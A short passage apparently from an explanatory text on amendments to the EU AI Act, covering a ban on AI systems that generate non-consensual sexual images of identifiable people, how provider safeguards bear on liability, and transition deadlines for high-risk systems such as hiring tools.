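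One of those bans, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Gillis and colleagues classify the Act's earlier bans as rules that apply before training, but according to the amending law, the new ban does not stop a provider from developing the technical ability to make such images. For systems not designed for this purpose, the ban applies if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider is therefore judged by its precautions, as in the model's inspections, and does not automatically break the law when a user gets past them.

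If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk requirements will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Other systems have no final deadline, so companies may have a reason to leave an old system alone even when a redesign would make it safer.
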